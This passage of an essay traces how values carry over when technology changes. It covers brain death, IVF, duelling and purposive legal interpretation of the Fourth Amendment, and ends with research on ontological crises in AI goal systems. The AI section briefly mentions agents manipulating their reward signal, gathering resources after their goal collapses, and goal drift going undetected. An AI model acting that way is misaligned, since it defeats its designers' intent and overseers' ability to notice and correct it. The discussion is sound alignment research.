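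Critics have focused on the second reason ever since, because it suggests that the committee changed the definition of death to get organs. In 1981 a presidential commission defended the change on more principled grounds. It argued that death had always meant the end of the organism as an integrated whole, that the brain does the integrating, and that a stopped heart had only ever been a sign that this integration had ended. On that account, the commission kept the old concept of death and applied it with a better test. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, the model statute that came out of the commission's work, counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". American states adopted it or something close to it.

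The neurologist Alan Shewmon later challenged this defence by collecting cases in which bodies that met the brain criterion went on digesting food, healing wounds and fighting infections, in one case for about twenty years. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the argument from integration no longer worked in its existing form. Most of its members kept the criterion but gave a different reason for it, that an organism must be able to act on its surroundings to get what it needs, as it does when it breathes. This change of justification makes it harder to believe that the criterion simply followed from what people had always meant by death.

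Some families never accepted brain death as death. When a hospital in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath dead in 2013, her mother moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. Her heart kept beating until 2018. Medical practice also does not fully match the statute, because the usual tests do not check whether the hypothalamus, which regulates hormones, still works, and in some patients it does. A drafting committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which prepares model laws for the states, tried to rewrite the act but stopped in 2023 because its members could not agree. In 2025 the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar and two colleagues argued in the *New York Times* for widening the definition to include irreversibly comatose patients on life support, so that surgeons could recover more organs. Their proposal revived the suspicion, which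 had followed the Harvard committee, that death was being redefined to obtain organs.

Throughout the dispute, most people have agreed that surgeons may not kill a patient for organs, but they have disagreed about who is already dead. The ventilator forced people to define "dead" more precisely than they had ever needed to, though it did not obviously weaken the old value.

### In vitro fertilisation

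Opinion on IVF moved much faster. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought that producing a "test-tube baby", which no laboratory could yet do, would be against God's will. In 1971, Britain's Medical Research Council declined to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work, partly because it feared for the safety of the children. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in July 1978. In a Gallup poll that summer, about 60 percent of Americans favoured the procedure, and just over half said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child.

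The two polls asked different questions, so their figures do not measure a shift precisely. Much of the public discussion before 1978 concerned deformed babies and factory-like reproduction, while the Gallup respondents had seen photographs of an ordinary girl with married parents. People who had feared for the child could drop their objection because they had learned a fact, without changing their values. IVF also served the very old wish of infertile couples to have children of their own.

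Other objections to IVF did not depend on how the baby turned out. The Vatican condemned IVF in 1987 because it separates conception from sex between spouses and because clinics discard embryos. In 2024 Gallup found that 82 percent of Americans considered IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent considered it acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from it. That February the Alabama Supreme Court had ruled that such embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law. Clinics stopped treatments, and within weeks the legislature gave clinics legal protection without settling whether embryos are children. People can widely accept a technology and still disagree for decades about one of the values it affects.

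### Duels and meat

Hopster and colleagues looked for general patterns by comparing the sexual revolution, the adoption of the plough, the end of duelling in Britain, and the changing treatment of farm animals.

For most of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries, gentlemen duelled over insults with swords, which took years of training. Pistols replaced swords during the eighteenth century. They were so inaccurate that duellists often missed, and custom discouraged the sights and rifled barrels that would have improved their aim. A man could also prove his courage by standing under fire and then shooting into the air. Hopster and colleagues suggest that pistols ended the duel by opening it to merchants and tradesmen, who could fire one without an aristocrat's training. Once they did, duelling no longer marked a man out as a gentleman, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it looked ridiculous.

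Robert Shoemaker, the main historian they rely on for the weapons, disagrees with this explanation. His London records show a growing proportion of duellists from outside the gentry, but the great majority in both periods he studied were gentlemen. He thinks duelling declined because people came to expect a gentleman to be gentle and self-controlled, and because a man could now defend his name in court or in the newspapers. If Shoemaker is right, the idea of honour changed first and pistols had little to do with it.

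The farm animal case is unresolved. In a 2015 Gallup survey, nearly a third of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in Europe and North America has risen steadily since the 1960s. Vaccines and antibiotics made factory farming possible, and industrial buildings hide it from customers. Activists use cameras and social media to show what happens inside. Hopster and colleagues think that meat grown from cells could lead people to condemn factory farming, because people find it easier to condemn a practice once they have an acceptable alternative. They draw on Pleasants, who argues that the availability of wage labour helped people see slavery as something they could abolish.

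Hopster and colleagues use the four episodes to identify five roles that technology can play. It can give people new options and make existing ones easier or harder, two roles that are also among Danaher and Sætra's six mechanisms. It can also unsettle an established norm, and people can use it deliberately to change a morality or defend it. The fifth role is to create a "moral niche", an environment in which some norms survive more easily than others, as plough farming favoured the rule that women belong at home. Technology can therefore preserve a value for centuries as well as disturb it.

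### How much of the old value survived

These cases are hard to count because, as in the airspace case, the answer depends on how one states the value. Still, the concerns behind the rules lasted better than the rules. People kept caring about their daughters' prospects, about not killing patients and about having children, while they changed their rules on premarital sex, the signs of death and conception in a laboratory. This is an assumption of the contraception model, in which parents care about the same things in 1900 and 2000 and only their teaching changes.

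The values most clearly lost are standards that people once prized in themselves. Hopster notes that chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the Western world since the 1960s. The duelling code disappeared, although a gentler idea of honour survived. The plough is an example of the opposite failure, in which people kept a rule after the circumstances that had made it useful were gone. People's stated values about farm animals have diverged from their behaviour, and neither has yet changed to match the other.

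The speed of change seems to depend on who has to act. Institutions that needed an answer produced one quickly. The Harvard committee reported within a year of the first heart transplant, and a model statute followed in 1981. Individuals also adjusted quickly when they had a clear benefit and a reassuring example, as with IVF. Norms that families teach their children took longer to change. Public approval of premarital sex trailed practice by decades, partly because older generations had grown up when the risks were greater. Gender norms from plough farming have lasted for generations after most families left the land. But a quick ruling does not end the argument, since people still dispute the Harvard committee's answer more than half a century later.

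Resistance came most often from religious bodies, and in several cases from the law. Resisters had reasons beyond custom. According to Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, English parishes had a financial reason to condemn premarital sex because they had to feed abandoned infants. One Irish parish paid a woman to carry foundlings secretly into the next parish. Better contraception reduced these costs, which weakened the reason to condemn premarital sex. The Catholic objection to IVF has lasted because it rests on a view of marriage and the embryo, which improvements in the technique cannot address.

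### Was technology the cause?

Hopster and colleagues say that technology never determines moral change alone, and the history of contraception illustrates this. Margaret Sanger campaigned for birth control for decades, and in the 1950s her organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick paid for research that led to the pill. Some of the people who wanted a different sexual morality therefore funded the technology that helped to bring it about. Scholars have also described a sexual revolution in the 1920s, decades before the pill reached the market in the early 1960s, and teenagers' use of the pill was limited. These facts suggest that the pill sped up a change that was already under way, although many accounts give it the leading role.

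Law can also have similar effects without a new device. In 1804 the French civil code barred the authorities from asking who a child's father was, and around the same time hospitals received orders to accept abandoned children. By 1816 about 40 percent of births in Paris were outside marriage, though some mothers had come from elsewhere to give birth unnoticed. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues take this as evidence that people respond to incentives. It also shows that historians cannot assume contraception caused a change in sexual behaviour.

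The plough study comes closest to isolating a cause, because it compares many societies that had the technology with many that did not, and uses soil and climate to address the possibility that values came first. Nobody can make this comparison for the ventilator, which reached all rich countries within a few decades, so the best evidence is the order of events and the reasons people gave at the time. The Harvard committee named ventilated patients and transplantation as its reasons for acting. This is fairly strong evidence that technology prompted the decision, though it does not show that technology determined what the committee decided.

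A further problem is that the cases Hopster and colleagues selected can show how technology changes values, but not how often. They chose duelling because the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had already called its end a moral revolution, and contraception because people so often discuss it in those terms. To find out how often values change, one would have to list technologies without regard to their moral effects and count how many were followed by a change. Many important inventions may have left values largely unchanged. Some values also persist while others change. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ask why people dropped the ban on premarital sex so quickly but kept religious rules about food, and guess that sexual desire gave people an unusually strong motive to drop the ban.

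### Change and progress

None of these studies shows that the new values are better. Hopster and colleagues deliberately leave that question aside, and they list drawbacks even where many readers will see progress. The pill, for example, often leaves women with sole responsibility for contraception and exposes them to side effects, including a higher risk of stroke. Most people now regret how the plough changed values. The norm of dividing work between men and women spread because it produced more food, which is not evidence that it was fair to women.

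The end of duelling shows that a welcome change can come about for poor reasons. People made moral arguments against duels throughout their heyday, but gentlemen went on fighting. If Hopster and colleagues are right about the pistol, gentlemen finally stopped because duelling had become common and no longer set them apart from tradesmen. A historian who looked only at the outcome could easily mistake this for a discovery that duelling was wrong.

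## Can a rule be carried over by asking what it was for?

Most of the changes in the historical cases happened without anyone following a method. Judges, however, have to settle particular disputes and give reasons, and one method they use to apply an old rule in new circumstances is *purposive interpretation*. The judge first works out the rule's purpose, meaning the good its makers wanted to achieve or the harm they wanted to prevent. She then identifies the facts they relied on when they chose its wording. Finally, she asks which reading serves that purpose now that some of those facts have changed. The main rival method, *textual interpretation* or textualism, holds judges to the ordinary meaning of the words, even when the result serves the purpose badly.

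### Why the words run out

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general reason why no wording can cover every future case. In *Verifiability* (1945), he imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. People who had always used the word "cat" without trouble would not know whether it applied, because they had never needed to decide about such a creature. Waismann called this feature of words *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over how many grains make one, and they could remove the vagueness by agreeing on a number. No such agreement would remove open texture, because a definition covers only the possibilities its author thought of.

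The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In 1958 he discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. An ordinary car falls within the settled "core" of the word "vehicle", but roller skates and toy cars fall in a "penumbra", where the word's meaning alone is not enough to tell whether the rule applies. Lon Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but if the rule exists to keep visitors safe, it is hard to believe that the rule bans the memorial.

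In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that the purposive method is harder than it looks because rule-makers can't foresee all the facts and haven't fully settled their aims. The people who banned vehicles from the park had cars in mind and wanted quiet. They never considered how much quiet they would give up to let children drive electric toy cars. When a toy car arrives, somebody has to weigh the quiet against the children's pleasure, and that choice makes the original aim more definite. A judge could therefore know everything the rule-makers thought and still not know whether the ban should cover toy cars.

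### Reading as translation

Lawrence Lessig's *Fidelity in Translation* (1993), an article about the U.S. Constitution, describes the method at length and compares judges to translators. A translator who renders an idiom word for word loses its meaning. Similarly, a judge who keeps to an old reading may change what a rule does, because the rule's effect depends on facts outside the text. Lessig's judge therefore studies the text's original context and the one in which she has to apply it, then looks for the reading that means in the new context what the original reading meant in the old one.

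The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, which was several weeks' wages for a labourer in 1791. The threshold kept small disputes away from juries until inflation made it too low to do so. Someone applying the rule according to its purpose would raise the figure, but courts have left it unchanged.

Lessig set limits on how judges should translate rules. He thought a judge should not improve a rule she dislikes, just as a translator should not improve a bad poem. He also thought courts should hold back when translating a rule would draw them into choices the public sees as political. These limits restrain judges but don't help them find a rule's purpose.

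### From wiretaps to phone records

The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures, and requires warrants to be specific and based on probable cause. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the latest of many U.S. Supreme Court decisions about new technology, Justice Elena Kagan repeated an earlier statement that the amendment's "basic purpose" is to protect people's privacy and security against arbitrary invasions by officials.

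The Americans who ratified the amendment in 1791 could take three things for granted. An official who wanted to know what people said or kept at home usually had to go inside. Following someone for weeks took so many officers that it rarely happened. People kept most of their private papers themselves. New technology has since changed all three.

In the 1920s, federal agents tapped the phone lines of Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, without entering his property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because the wires "are not part of his house or office". According to the ABA Journal's *June 4, 1928*, the vote was 5–4, and Chief Justice William Howard Taft read the amendment as covering only material things. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, arguing that inventions now let the government find out "what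 is whispered in the closet". The National Constitution Center describes his dissent as a challenge to translate old principles so that people would keep at least as much privacy as they had at the founding. Taft's reading left the rule unchanged, but the rule protected less in practice as people moved their conversations onto the telephone. Brandeis wanted to reinterpret the amendment so that those conversations would still be protected.

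The Court adopted his view in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles and recorded Charles Katz passing on illegal bets. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though no agent had entered the booth, because the amendment "protects people, not places". Courts still use the test from a concurring opinion, which says that the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In *Katz*, the Court kept the purpose of protecting private life from officials and dropped the requirement of a physical trespass.

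Justice Hugo Black, who had dissented in *Causby*, also dissented in *Katz*. He agreed that nobody in 1791 could have foreseen wiretaps, but noted that eavesdroppers had long listened under windows and that the common law treated them as a nuisance. If the framers had wanted to restrict evidence from eavesdropping, he argued, they would have used words that did so. The objection is good because it denies that the relevant facts had changed. A defender of *Katz* can answer that people could look outside for an eavesdropper and lower their voices, whereas Katz had no practical way to detect the device.

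In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents in a car across the street pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon. Parts of the building were unusually hot, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Court held 5–4 that using the imager was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, was probably the best-known textualist of his generation, yet he reasoned from what the amendment had achieved. He wrote that the Court had to preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed in 1791, when nobody could have learned such details without going inside. The decision therefore preserved the security of the home by changing what counts as intruding on it.

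Scalia limited this ruling to devices that are "not in general public use". If every household bought a thermal imager, the protection might lapse without any court or legislature deciding that homes deserve less privacy, which would be close to value drift.

Phone records affected the facts behind two earlier US Supreme Court rulings on privacy. *United States v. Knotts* (1983) held that police could follow a car with a radio beeper, because anyone on the road could see where it went. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that bank customers lose their expectation of privacy in records they hand over to the bank, a rule called the third-party doctrine. Both rulings seemed to favour the police when they obtained a phone company's records of where Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, had been.

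In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court nevertheless held, again 5–4, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. Prolonged surveillance had been rare because it was difficult and expensive, but phone records let police cheaply reconstruct anybody's past movements, including visits to private homes. The Court kept the aim of preventing what a 1948 opinion had called "a too permeating police surveillance", and limited the earlier rules about public movements and shared records. In effect, it created a legal protection to replace one that had come from the cost of police work rather than from any legal rule.

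### The geofence case

*Carpenter* left open whether obtaining location data for a shorter period would count as a search. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) describes *Chatrie* as a case about just a few hours of data. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant ordering Google to hand over location data for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers chose nine of them, received their movements over two hours, and then got the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

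Six justices held on June 29, 2026 that the police had conducted a search. Kagan, writing for five of them, compared the data with the records in *Carpenter*. Google could place a phone within about 20 metres and logged its position about 720 times a day. Carpenter's phone company had logged his position 101 times a day, within areas ranging from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles.

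The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Kagan replied that they can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that whether police have searched does not depend on how much they find. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the location service on. Kagan answered that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and that Google repeatedly prompted users to turn this service on. The rule's purpose stayed the same as in *Carpenter*, and the Court rejected the idea that police can collect a few hours of location data without it counting as a search.

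The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The appeals court may also consider whether the evidence is admissible anyway because officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Fritze (2026), in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*, called the decision relatively limited, while Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, predicted "seismic waves" in the law. Both descriptions are fair, because the reasoning covers phone location records that police seek from technology companies, but the procedure itself is already obsolete. In July 2025 Google moved the data onto users' devices, and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

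Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the *Katz* test, which he thinks has no basis in the Constitution's text or history. He asked instead whether the data were among Chatrie's "effects", a word that in 1791 meant personal property of almost any kind. Google described the information in its terms as the user's own, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, so Gorsuch treated it as an electronic diary. On this approach the word keeps its old meaning and covers a new object, much as the freedom of speech covers speech on the internet.

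Alito also started from history and reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined a client who lets a travel agency keep a log of their road trips in return for advice. In the nineteenth century a grand jury could have demanded the log, and lawyers would not have called that a search. So textual and historical arguments, like arguments about purpose, did not produce agreement in this case.

### How people without legal training do it

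Fuller and Hart disagreed partly about how people actually think, and experiments can test that. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, gave volunteers short stories in which a rule's text conflicted with its purpose. In one study, a restaurant owner bans dogs after one annoys the customers. Of the participants who read about a badly behaved dog, 97 percent said it broke the rule, compared with 48 percent of those who read about a guide dog and 7 percent of those who read about a goldfish.

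Another study used four rules, including a ban on shoes in a flat whose owner wants clean floors. A guest who tries on brand-new shoes breaks the text of that rule but not its purpose, while a barefoot guest with muddy feet does the reverse. Across the four rules, the estimated chance that participants would see a violation was 62 percent when only the text was broken and 22 percent when only the purpose was. Participants seemed to give more weight to text, but they had also answered separate questions about the text and the purpose, and Struchiner and colleagues suspected that those questions had affected their judgments about violations.

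They therefore ran an experiment with 364 people and asked only some of them to judge whether the person in the story was morally blameworthy. Those who were not asked rated the two kinds of violation almost equally on a seven-point scale, at 3.46 for breaking the text and 3.54 for defeating the purpose. Those who were asked gave ratings of 4.58 for breaking the text and 3.45 for defeating the purpose. Participants who had already given a moral opinion apparently took the question about the rule to be about its wording. In later experiments, people departed from the literal text more often under time pressure than after a forced delay. People therefore seem to consider a rule's purpose even when they judge quickly.

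In one story about new technology, a law forbids sending text messages at the wheel after a driver causes a fatal crash while typing on her phone. Felipe then crashes while dictating a message aloud. Across the 24 borderline stories, including Felipe's, judgements that someone had broken the rule were about as strongly correlated with other participants' judgements of blame (0.61) as with their judgements that the person had violated its wording (0.55). The samples were volunteers recruited through social media, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. The stories also told participants what the rules were for, so the experiments show that people use a purpose when they know it, but not how well they can work out the purpose of an old rule.

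Sometimes a new technology arrives before there is a rule about it. Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied such a case in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). Participants read about people who fish in a shared lake, where a new, more powerful hook becomes available. The fish can survive if a few people use it, but not if many do. Participants objected more to one man using the hook when many others also wanted to use it, even though his use alone would do no harm. Levine and colleagues modelled this as *universalisation*, in which people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same felt free to do it.

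Universalisation can partly replace the purposive method when nobody recorded a rule's purpose. People could fish as they liked while their hooks were too weak to empty the lake, and participants saw that this was no longer true with the new hook. They still cared about keeping fish in the lake. The test is most useful when harm builds up as more people join in, and less useful for something like a wiretap, where a single use can wrong somebody.

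In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people when someone may skip a queue, for example at a deli or an airport. Their judgements depended on factors such as how long the others would have to wait, how much the person would gain, and what would happen if everyone did the same. Someone who lets a desperate traveller go first still believes in queues, so this kind of exception reapplies the value behind them.

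### Four objections

One can state a rule's purpose narrowly or broadly. The Fourth Amendment might exist to keep officials out of houses, to keep private life from officials, or to limit the government's power over citizens in general. The first purpose supports Taft in *Olmstead*, the second supports *Katz*, and the third might restrict surveillance that no court has yet called a search. In a 1989 case about a different part of the Constitution, Scalia proposed that judges use the most specific relevant tradition they can find. That would leave judges less freedom, but for searches it might well lead back to *Olmstead*. Scalia himself used a broader purpose in *Kyllo*.

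A more promising reply is to choose the narrowest purpose that explains the whole rule. Keeping officials out of houses doesn't explain why the amendment also protects papers and effects. Limiting government power in general doesn't explain why an officer with a valid warrant may search a whole house. This test rules out those two extremes, but people can still disagree about what counts as private.

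Purposes that once led to the same result can also start to lead to different ones. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig imagined a program that the FBI sends across the internet to look for a stolen government document. It inspects every hard disk without slowing the computer, and reports back only if it finds the document. Unlike an eighteenth-century search, it neither disturbs people nor exposes the private affairs of the innocent. The program is acceptable if the Fourth Amendment exists to spare people the burden of a search, but not if it exists to stop officials from inspecting people they have no reason to suspect. The framers never had to choose between these purposes, so their writings may not settle the question. Lessig called this a *latent ambiguity*, and thought that judges have to make the choice themselves because translation can't resolve it. This is an instance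 of underdetermination, in which all past judgements fit several extensions of a value.

Older cases can sometimes help distinguish purposes that seem to coincide. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2011 that courts adjust the Fourth Amendment to restore the earlier balance of power between police and suspects. In *Olmstead*, *Katz* and *Kyllo* the new technology helped the police, so his theory is hard to tell apart from one based on privacy. But the car also helped criminals, who could drive off before police got a warrant. In 1925 the Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant if they had good grounds. Kerr's theory explains that decision well, whereas no one would have expected it from a concern for privacy alone.

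A more suspicious critic will say that judges invent purposes afterwards to justify what they already wanted to do. The "basic purpose" that Kagan cited in *Chatrie* is open to this charge. She took it from *Carpenter*, which had taken it from a 1967 decision, issued 176 years after the amendment's ratification and in the same year as *Katz*. Statements of purpose made before a dispute are better evidence, because nobody knew then which side they would favour. Kagan's opinion also cites one of these, an 1886 judgment about protecting "the privacies of life", which came decades before the wiretap dispute, though it is still the view of a judge writing long after ratification. Keeping a rule while replacing its justification, as the President's Council on Bioethics did with brain death, is a reason for doubt, although the new justification may still be a good one.

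Even if judges could find a rule's true purpose, textualists would still object that new cases belong to legislatures. Taft said in *Olmstead* that Congress could exclude wiretap evidence if it wished, and Alito argued in *Chatrie* that legislatures bear the main responsibility for regulating new methods of investigation. Legislators can hold hearings and write detailed rules, and voters can remove them. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer also argued that following the text is quicker than working out the best answer to every case, and that judges who try to work it out may make more mistakes. A clear text also lets people who disagree about its purpose know what it requires of them.

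The history of wiretapping partly supports this objection. Milestone Documents' *Louis D. Brandeis* notes that Congress outlawed wiretapping in 1934, only six years after *Olmstead*. But the Justice Department read the statute as barring agents only from telling people outside the government what they heard, and tapping continued. Congress passed a detailed law on wiretap warrants in 1968, the year after *Katz*. Leaving a constitutional right entirely to legislators is also awkward, because one reason for having the right is to restrain them. And textualism is mostly a view about who should decide, so even where legislators should, they still have to work out what privacy requires once people carry phones.

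### Specifying a norm or comparing cases

The philosopher Henry Richardson proposed a way to carry norms over that relies less on historical purpose. In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he argued that people often make a general norm more specific, by adding clauses about who may do what, when, how or to whom, rather than deducing an answer from it or weighing it against another norm. Anything that satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one, and the added clauses must be relevant to the general norm. For example, "officials must respect people's privacy" might become "officials must respect people's privacy by getting a warrant before they obtain phone location records". People can defend the new version by showing that it fits better with their other norms than the alternatives do.

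This makes it easy to see what has stayed the same, because the general norm remains in view. But a specification can't cover more than the norm it starts from. If the amendment protects only material things, no added clause will make it cover a telephone conversation, so Brandeis first had to show that the amendment had a broader basis. Several specifications may also fit equally well with people's other beliefs.

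Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin started from cases instead. Both had worked with a national commission on the ethics of medical research in the 1970s, where they noticed that members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but gave different principles as their reasons. Their book *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988) defends *casuistry*, or reasoning from *paradigm cases*, in which nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. A casuist compares a new case with the paradigms and is less confident about it the less it resembles any of them.

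One of the main historical examples is the Christian ban on usury, which originally meant any charge for a loan. The central case was a lender who profited from a poor neighbour's distress. As commerce grew, merchants borrowed to trade, and a lender might give up a profitable investment to supply the money. Theologians gradually accepted payment for such losses, and for the risks that partners shared, but they still condemned lenders who exploited their neighbours. This suggests that they were reapplying the original value to new circumstances. By the time ordinary interest had become respectable, though, many people no longer thought that charging for a loan needed a special excuse, which looks more like a revision of the value.

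Casuists don't need to agree on a purpose before they begin, which helps when the rule is old and its makers left few explanations. But a new case can resemble more than one paradigm. Chatrie's location record was a personal account of where he had been, like the diary Gorsuch described. A company also compiled it and used it for business, like the travel agency log Alito described. To decide which resemblance matters more, a casuist has to ask why diaries deserved protection and business records did not, which brings back the question of purpose.

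## What happens to a goal when its concepts no longer fit the world?

Judges deciding what counts as a "search" could argue about the word, ask what the rule was for and compare cases. A machine whose goal is a mathematical function can do none of this unless somebody has built in a way. The function accepts only certain inputs, so if the machine stops describing the world in those terms, it can no longer use the goal to decide what to do.

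An *ontology*, in this literature, is the set of things and properties an agent uses to describe the world. The computer engineer Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its ontology contains coins, sofas and people, and its utility function assigns higher numbers to states where it has found more coins. A prankster then replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics. The utility function requires a list of household objects as input, so it returns an error when given a list of particles, and the robot stops. It stops even though the coins haven't moved and its new model of the house is more accurate than the old one.

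In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) used the term *ontological crisis* for a situation in which an agent's goal refers to an ontology the agent has given up. His example is an agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. Programmers could prevent the crisis by never letting the ontology change, but that would make the agent much less capable. They also can't just wait and write the goal in the new terms, because they may not understand an ontology the agent has learned for itself.

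### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a procedure for agents that use *finite state models*, which have a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves from one state to another with probabilities listed in a table for that action. The agent then receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state, and one more table lists the probabilities of the readings for each state.

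Suppose an agent has a utility function U over the states of an old model, O₀, but now believes a new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ from each state of O₁ to a state of O₀. The agent can then rate a new state s by the utility of its old counterpart, U(φ(s)). The map can also assign probabilities to several old states, in which case the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

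He wanted φ to depend on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone had labelled their states. If the models are nearly the same apart from the labels, φ should match them up nearly one to one. To measure this he added a second map, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new, which need not be a true inverse. One can predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The best pair of maps makes such predictions as accurate as possible in both directions, and also gets the sensor readings right. In symbols, it minimises

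Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

Tˣ is the table of movements for action x, and A is the table of sensor readings. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. Nearly everyone would expect it to still try to stand at the right end, though de Blanc allowed that, at a stretch, one might defend choosing the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

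His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the squares next to the ends with the old second and third squares. It matched the new middle square with the old second and third squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map, the right end has a utility of 1 and every other square has a utility of 0, as one would intuitively expect.

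That goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensor already singles out the right-hand end. Suppose the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square from the left. The same map would give 1 to the new second square and 0.503 to the middle one. Giving the middle square about half the value is reasonable if the agent liked the original square for being near a heater, but not if it needed the one square with a door. The procedure can't distinguish these cases because it chooses φ without using the goal or the reasons for it. Sotala's driver on the toll road had the same problem.

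De Blanc noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, which is true at the ends of the corridor but much less so in the middle. After both translations, an agent that was certain it was on the new middle square would assign that square a probability of only 0.276, and each of its neighbours about 0.36. Any pair of maps would lose some information, because a model with four squares can't keep five squares distinct.

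He called the method ad hoc and listed its limits. It applies only to finite models with the same actions and sensors. The search can stop at a pair of maps that no small change improves, even when a better pair exists. The computation is not feasible for large models. So the procedure does not guarantee that the agent will find the best translation, or that the best translation will preserve what its designers cared about.

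### Can an agent avoid the crisis?

One way to keep a goal usable when an agent's concepts change is to define it by the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, a theoretical agent described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way because it only tries to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people build agents to change the outside world. The signal is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. Some engineers still defend the approach because a machine's model will always include its own sensors, however much the model improves.

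Critics also doubted that the crisis would happen as de Blanc described. If an agent states its goal and all its hypotheses in one ontology, it can never leave that ontology. It will either become more and more confused or describe the new facts in the old terms. For example, an agent that can believe only in four-square corridors would explain the extra step by assuming that one of its moves had failed. Its utility function would still produce numbers, but they might no longer measure what its designers intended.

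This objection is right about such agents, but the designers' problem remains, because a goal attached to a badly distorted picture of the world can do as much harm as a missing one. De Blanc partly anticipated this in his suggestion for practice. He expected an agent to spread its belief over many ontologies from the start. Its programmers would state the goal in one ontology and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on, but they would still need a good translation.

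*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that starts without a predefined goal. It plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and aims the player has to discover. The agent is told which actions it can take but not what they do. It treats the kinds of object in the game, the rules and the reward as unknown, and keeps several candidate goals open while it explores. This is sensible in a game, where somebody has already fixed what counts as winning, but people's values often lack such a fixed answer.

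How much harm an ontological crisis would do depends on how it ends. Dai's robot, which simply stops, is close to the best case. The entry on ontological crises on the forum LessWrong suggests that a machine that could no longer understand the world would pose no threat, while a subtler change might go unnoticed until something went wrong. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, thought the worst outcome would be a new goal that resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find it hard to detect. His critics thought he underestimated the danger of total collapse. A machine that can hardly affect anything it values may still gather resources for a tiny chance of doing so, and parts of it may keep running after the main goal has failed.

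### When a concept splits

Armstrong later gave a more general account, which covers goals that still apply after the model changes, but in more than one way. He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments in which the model is meant to work, each described by its features. Q gives the probability of some features given others. In the ideal gas law, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, and E contains ordinary conditions, where the law works well.

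A *refinement* of M is a new model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, that covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. Van der Waals's equation refines the ideal gas law by adding the space that the molecules take up, which differs from gas to gas. "A litre of gas" at a given temperature and pressure becomes a litre of a particular gas, such as nitrogen or oxygen. A map q takes new environments back to old ones, here by dropping the added feature. It applies only to the new environments that have an old counterpart, a set Armstrong calls E*₀.

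Now take a reward function R, which gives each old environment a number. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R* on the new features that agrees with R wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

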